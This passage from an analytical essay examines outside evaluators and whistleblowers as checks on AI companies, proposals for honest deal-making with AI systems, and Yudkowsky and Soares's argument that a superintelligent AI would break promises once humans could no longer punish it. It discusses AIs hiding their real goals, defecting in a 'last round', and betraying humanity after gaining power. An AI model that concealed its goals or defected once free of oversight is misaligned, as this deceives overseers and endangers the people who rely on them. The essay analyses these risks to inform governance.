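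A modest outside check should discourage moderate cheating, but deterring cheating when the temptation is greatest requires evaluators who miss almost nothing and can publish quickly, and current arrangements are far from meeting that standard.

### What the evaluators cannot see or say

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and describes in general terms what is missing. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,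 and readers cannot judge for themselves which one they would favor.

At OpenAI, the limits on access matter more. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run, but it could miss a breach in a different one. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which are the systems a company could most easily use to break a promise unseen. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so directors could act on a problem that the public never hears about.

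Access to employees and their messages is another gap. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. This will probably discourage employees who want to report a manager. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

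In September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He also thought Goodfire's part, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looked a lot like contract work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions METR's independence, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw. Friendship could make evaluators slower to suspect deceit, though it may also lead employees to tell them more.

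Money can compromise evaluators too. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that nobody has settled what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

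All of these checks are voluntary. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026, a few weeks before METR's team moved in, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. A company planning a serious breach could likewise end an evaluator's access first. Outsiders could at least treat the loss of access as a warning, if the evaluator was free to announce it.

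### Whistleblowers and accountability

Employees can learn of a breach the day it happens, without asking anyone for access. But they shorten the delay in detection only if they are willing to speak, and OpenAI's former non-disparagement agreements show how a company can discourage them from doing so.

Those agreements worried William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment and superalignment teams. Under OpenAI's early safety framework, an advisory group gave its opinion on whether a dangerous model was safe to release, but the chief executive could overrule it. Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the company could have fired a member who objected, then threatened to take away that person's equity if they told the government or the public.

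Saunders proposes eight principles for people who make decisions that could end in disaster. He prefers principles to case-by-case calculation because they can still help someone whose picture of the world is wrong or whose thinking has become corrupt. Several concern accountability:

- Seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and at the very least involve people with no money or power at stake.
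- Impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, which independent reviewers have checked.
- Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
- Notice when you can no longer uphold your principles, for example because others keep important information from you. Leaving is then the safest default.

His example for the third of these is the atomic bomb. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein helped to start the American project by warning President Roosevelt that such a weapon was possible. They gave up their influence at the start and had no way to get it back, so by 1945 they had no say in how the bomb was used. Szilárd and other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on stated terms before using it, but the petition never reached him.

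If people who expect a catastrophe soon help a company or government gain power that nobody can later check, they create a last round for everyone else, because the winner will no longer need anyone's trust. They should therefore agree on limits on that power before they hand it over.

Saunders supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to disclose their risk assessments and safety measures. It would also have protected employees who reported a danger of critical harm, even if no harm had happened and no law had been broken. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but a year later signed a narrower law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

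Legal protection is also worth less the longer it takes to arrive. If a company fires a whistleblower and a court awards compensation three years later, a person with the 50 percent forecast counts that award at an eighth of its value, just like the fine. Such a person may care less about losing a career but still has to pay next month's rent, so immediate support would help more than a generous award at the end of a long case.

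Whistleblowers can report only what they know, and a company can split a secret project among teams so that no one sees enough to recognise a breach. Employees who do recognise one may approve of it if they believe the company must win. An outside evaluator is less likely to share that belief, so whistleblowers and outside evaluators can each catch some breaches that the other would miss.

### Offering a deal to an AI

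AI systems can also face a last period. Companies regularly replace their models, and a model that expects to be withdrawn next month may have nothing to gain from its developers trusting it later. An AI that becomes powerful enough to do without people would also have no reason to fear their distrust.

Before that point, people might want to bargain with an AI whose goals differ from theirs. They could offer it computing power, or money for causes it favours, in return for evidence about its goals or an honest effort on safety research. The AI would usually deliver first, so that it could not take the payment and then betray its partners. But it would then have to trust them to pay. Once a company has the evidence, it no longer needs the AI's cooperation, and the AI cannot complain if the company has switched it off.

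An AI has good reasons to doubt a developer's offer, because developers control what it sees and remembers and routinely test it with invented situations. Suppose it would lose 20 points by revealing its real goals, and the company offers it 100 points to do so. The AI should accept if the offer has more than a 20 percent chance of being genuine. If it expects nine invented offers for every real one, the chance is only 10 percent, so it will refuse even a real offer that would have benefited both sides.

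Lukas Finnveden makes three proposals for dealing with this in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*:

1. Companies should never deceive an AI about deals. They would list the situations in which honest negotiation matters most, such as paying an AI for evidence of its goals, and would not stage fake versions of them.
2. They should choose a particular string of text and always tell the truth when it appears in what the AI reads. The company would filter the string out of messages from ordinary users, so that nobody else could misuse it.
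3. They should compensate an AI that suffers harm by helping people, especially if someone had deceived it about its situation.

Finnveden would still allow some deception. Researchers put models in invented situations to find out whether they would seize power if they could, and he considers these tests too valuable to give up. The tests also keep an AI from knowing when it has reached its last round, which gives it more reason to keep behaving well. But the same uncertainty makes the AI doubt honest offers. The special string would let developers keep the tests while marking the offers as real.

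The compensation proposal depends on humanity lasting long enough to pay. Finnveden expects that people will eventually have aligned superintelligent systems that can investigate the past and work out what each AI deserves. An AI that thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving and remaining in charge until then should value the promised payment at no more than half its full amount. Immediate payment would be more convincing, as it is with people.

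Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. The policy would reserve a pair of "honesty tags" for statements that need unusual trust, and only designated administrators could use them. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the logs and publish a report each quarter. The company would also encourage staff to report violations, and would promise not to retaliate against those who do.

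The draft also lets models check the company's record. Their training data would include internal documents and conversations about how staff apply the policy, and the company would not remove examples of violations. A new model could then learn how the company had treated earlier ones. This would give the company a reputation among its future models, even though each model might soon be gone.

The policy has exceptions. False statements between the tags could still appear in the general text on which models first train. A company that could not filter out the tags might also test a model with false tagged statements after training it not to rely on the tags. On compensation, the draft only states an intention and promises to save the models and records needed for a later payment. Forethought says it spent a few days on the draft and is not sure this is the best approach. It worries that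 a company might make a commitment, regret it and break it, which would damage the trust the company wanted to build.

No law stops people from defrauding an AI, so enforcement would fall mainly to the company. A quarterly report keeps the delay in detecting breaches short only if the compliance officer is honest and sees every breach. Outside evaluators could check the logs, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's evaluators have announced that they will.

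### Whether an AI would keep its side

The harder case is a bargain in which people deliver first, such as letting an AI grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to devote part of the universe's resources to a good future for humanity. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this example in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

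They argue that the AI would lack both of the reasons people have for keeping such a promise. They doubt that training an AI would happen to produce the distaste for cheating that humans evolved, and they say a superintelligence would not need to fear punishment. They compare such an AI to the European powers, which broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist and the Europeans saw themselves as being in the last round.

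In their view, a binding commitment would not solve the problem even if an AI could make one. Suppose a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first company's AI. The first company's AI would then have strong reason to want a deal. But people can't distinguish an AI that will keep its promise from one that is lying or is mistaken about what it will want later, and any test the AI offers them might be part of the deception.

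Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it does not. A buyer should pay $8,000 only if they are more than 80 percent sure that it works. A salesman who knows that the buyer can't tell the difference will bring out the broken cars. The programs described earlier avoid this problem by reading each other's code, but people cannot yet read an AI that way, let alone foresee what it will become.

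The weakest step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the confident prediction about an AI's values. Some Claude models often kept cooperating in the last round of the experiments described earlier, so training can evidently produce cooperation that continues after the usual incentive is gone, at least in small games. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, particularly if training has taught them to talk like honourable people. They expect this to fail as an AI becomes much more capable, and compare the mature system to an adult who does not feel bound by promises made at the age of four. Nobody has been able to test that prediction. However, their conclusion about the bargain does not require certainty that an AI would cheat. If humanity hands over control first, it needs to be very sure that the AI will keep its word, and people have no reliable way to be that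 sure.

The argument is therefore compatible with the deals Finnveden has in mind, in which a weaker AI delivers something people can check while they still control what happens next. But it is a strong reason not to give up power irrevocably in exchange for a promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their prediction entitles people to cheat. In mid-2024 some users found that ChatGPT gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they never meant to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this wrong, even though they doubt ChatGPT is conscious, because they think people owe fair dealing to anything that can make an agreement. Accounts of such tricks may also end up in later models' training data, giving those models one more reason to doubt a genuine offer.
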